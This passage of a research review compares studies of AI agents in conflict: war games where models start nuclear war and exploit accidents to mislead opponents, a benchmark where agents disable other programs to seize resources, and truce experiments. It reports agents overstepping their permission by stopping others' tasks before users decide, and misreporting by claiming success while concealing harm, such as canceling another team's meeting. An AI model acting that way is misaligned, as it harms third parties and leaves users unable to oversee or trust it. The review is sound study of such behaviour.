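The game also included accidents. Whenever a leader took an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. The chance was higher if the model judged a misunderstanding to be more likely. Only the leader who had the accident learned that it was one. At least one accident happened in 86% of games, and twice GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war only because an accident made its chosen action more severe.

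A leader could announce that an action had been an accident, but the models sometimes chose to exploit the accident instead. After one accident, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its opponent now believed it was more reckless than it really was, and planned to use that belief to keep its gains. The opponent would have found an admission hard to believe anyway, because it saw only the action and had no shared log to check.

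### When the other side can't fight back

Agents on ordinary computers often come into conflict with programs that can't negotiate or retaliate. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 such conflicts. In each, an existing task is doing useful work and holds something the agent needs for a new task, such as memory, a locked file or a meeting room. The agent can stop the existing task, but nobody has told it whether it may. The researchers checked that the new task worked when the resource was free and ran into problems when it was in use.

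The study tested 17 models with up to three coding tools. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its new task and the existing task failed. The rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5, at 25.2%, and highest for Qwen3.8-Max, at 61.2%, both in the coding tool Claude Code. One agent that had to book a room for eight people canceled another team's regular meeting and reported only that the booking had succeeded.

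The agents recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered with the existing task. They interfered in 36.1% of the runs where they did not explicitly recognize the conflict. Recognition clearly did not prevent interference, but it may not have made it more likely, since an agent has to notice a task before it can target it.

Even when agents reported the conflict to the user, they interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of runs and left the decision to the user in only 19.4%. Xie and colleagues also examined the final answers from runs in which an agent had deliberately and successfully taken over a resource. In 31.9% of these answers, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done, so the answer would not have told the owner of the failed task what had happened.

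Instructing agents to avoid harm had only a small effect. Adding a sentence that said the system was shared and asked the agent to avoid affecting existing work lowered the share of takeovers from about 44% to 38.2%. A sentence permitting the agent to stop other programs raised the share by about 6 percentage points from that baseline. Neither sentence made agents much more likely to recognize the conflict. An administrator who wants to protect a program would do better to remove the agent's power to stop it.

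Takeovers were rarest when the tasks could share a resource but would run more slowly as a result. They happened in 13.9% of conflicts over resources such as processor time and network capacity, compared with 54.5% of conflicts over locks and reservations. This fits the idea that sides can bargain more easily over something they can divide, although no bargaining took place here.

The same model made a different decision about whether to interfere in 17.9% of cases when it ran in the coding tool OpenCode instead of Claude Code. The tool may affect how an agent responds to a conflict, but chance could explain much of this difference because the researchers ran most cases only once under each condition.

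### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the contrast with certainty.

| Study | Opponent | What counted as success | Was a truce a listed move? | Could a human decide? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two copies of the same model | Completing the user's task, with no score | No | Yes, if the agents stopped and asked | Truce in 98% of Mythos 5 episodes |
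| Ricci | Another model | Winning, worth 3 points against 1 for a draw | Yes | No | 3 of 46 ceasefires accepted |
| Payne | Another model in 18 games, a copy in 3 | Holding more territory | Yes, but only as a proposal | No | No concessions |
| Xie and colleagues | A task that could not negotiate | Completing the user's task | No | Yes, if the agent stopped and reported | Takeover in 44.5% of runs |

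Scoring is the most convincing explanation for the refusals in the two games. Neither game had a peaceful outcome that was better for both sides than fighting, so an agent that understood the rules had little reason to stop. The agents on the server had no score under which one agent's gain was another's loss, and they could reasonably assume that their users belonged to the same organization and would want a working service more than a victory.

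An easy test of this explanation would be to make a draw in Age of LLM worth 2 points instead of 1. Each side would then do better with peace whenever its chance of winning was below two thirds, so in an even match both would gain by accepting. If the models still refused, the score could not be the main reason.

The outcome also depends on the model. When Anthropic changed only the model in the same conflict, the older models usually ended up using force or fighting endlessly, while Mythos 5 usually reached a truce. But a model that can make peace does not do so in every setting. Opus 4.8 agents made truces on the server, yet the model was also one of the 15 in Age of LLM, which together accepted only three ceasefires.

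Being copies of each other was not enough to make agents stop fighting, since the older models on the server and the models in three of Payne's games also faced copies of themselves. Copies may still find it easier to agree once they try. In another experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a project the same name, so copies may well think of the same terms for a truce. Copies can also make the same mistake at the same time. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

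Listing a truce among the possible moves seems to matter little. Agents in both games had that option and hardly used it, while the agents on the server came up with truces on their own. Access to a human was not enough either, since most ClashBench agents that reported a conflict did not wait for an answer. That access may still have helped on the server, where agents could stop to ask without giving up the task.

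The risk of retaliation may explain the contrast between the server and ClashBench. On the server, a rival could undo an agent's work within minutes, so continued fighting could leave every agent with nothing. In ClashBench, a single command usually won the resource for good. This explanation is untested because Xie and colleagues did not include an opponent that could strike back.

The four studies also never put agents from different companies into a conflict like the one on the server, where peace was possible and nobody scored the agents. A useful next experiment would include such agents, another agent that offers a truce in order to attack, and a human who takes twenty minutes to answer. It should also continue well after the agents agree to a truce, because Anthropic reports how many episodes reached one but not whether the agents would still have kept it the next day.
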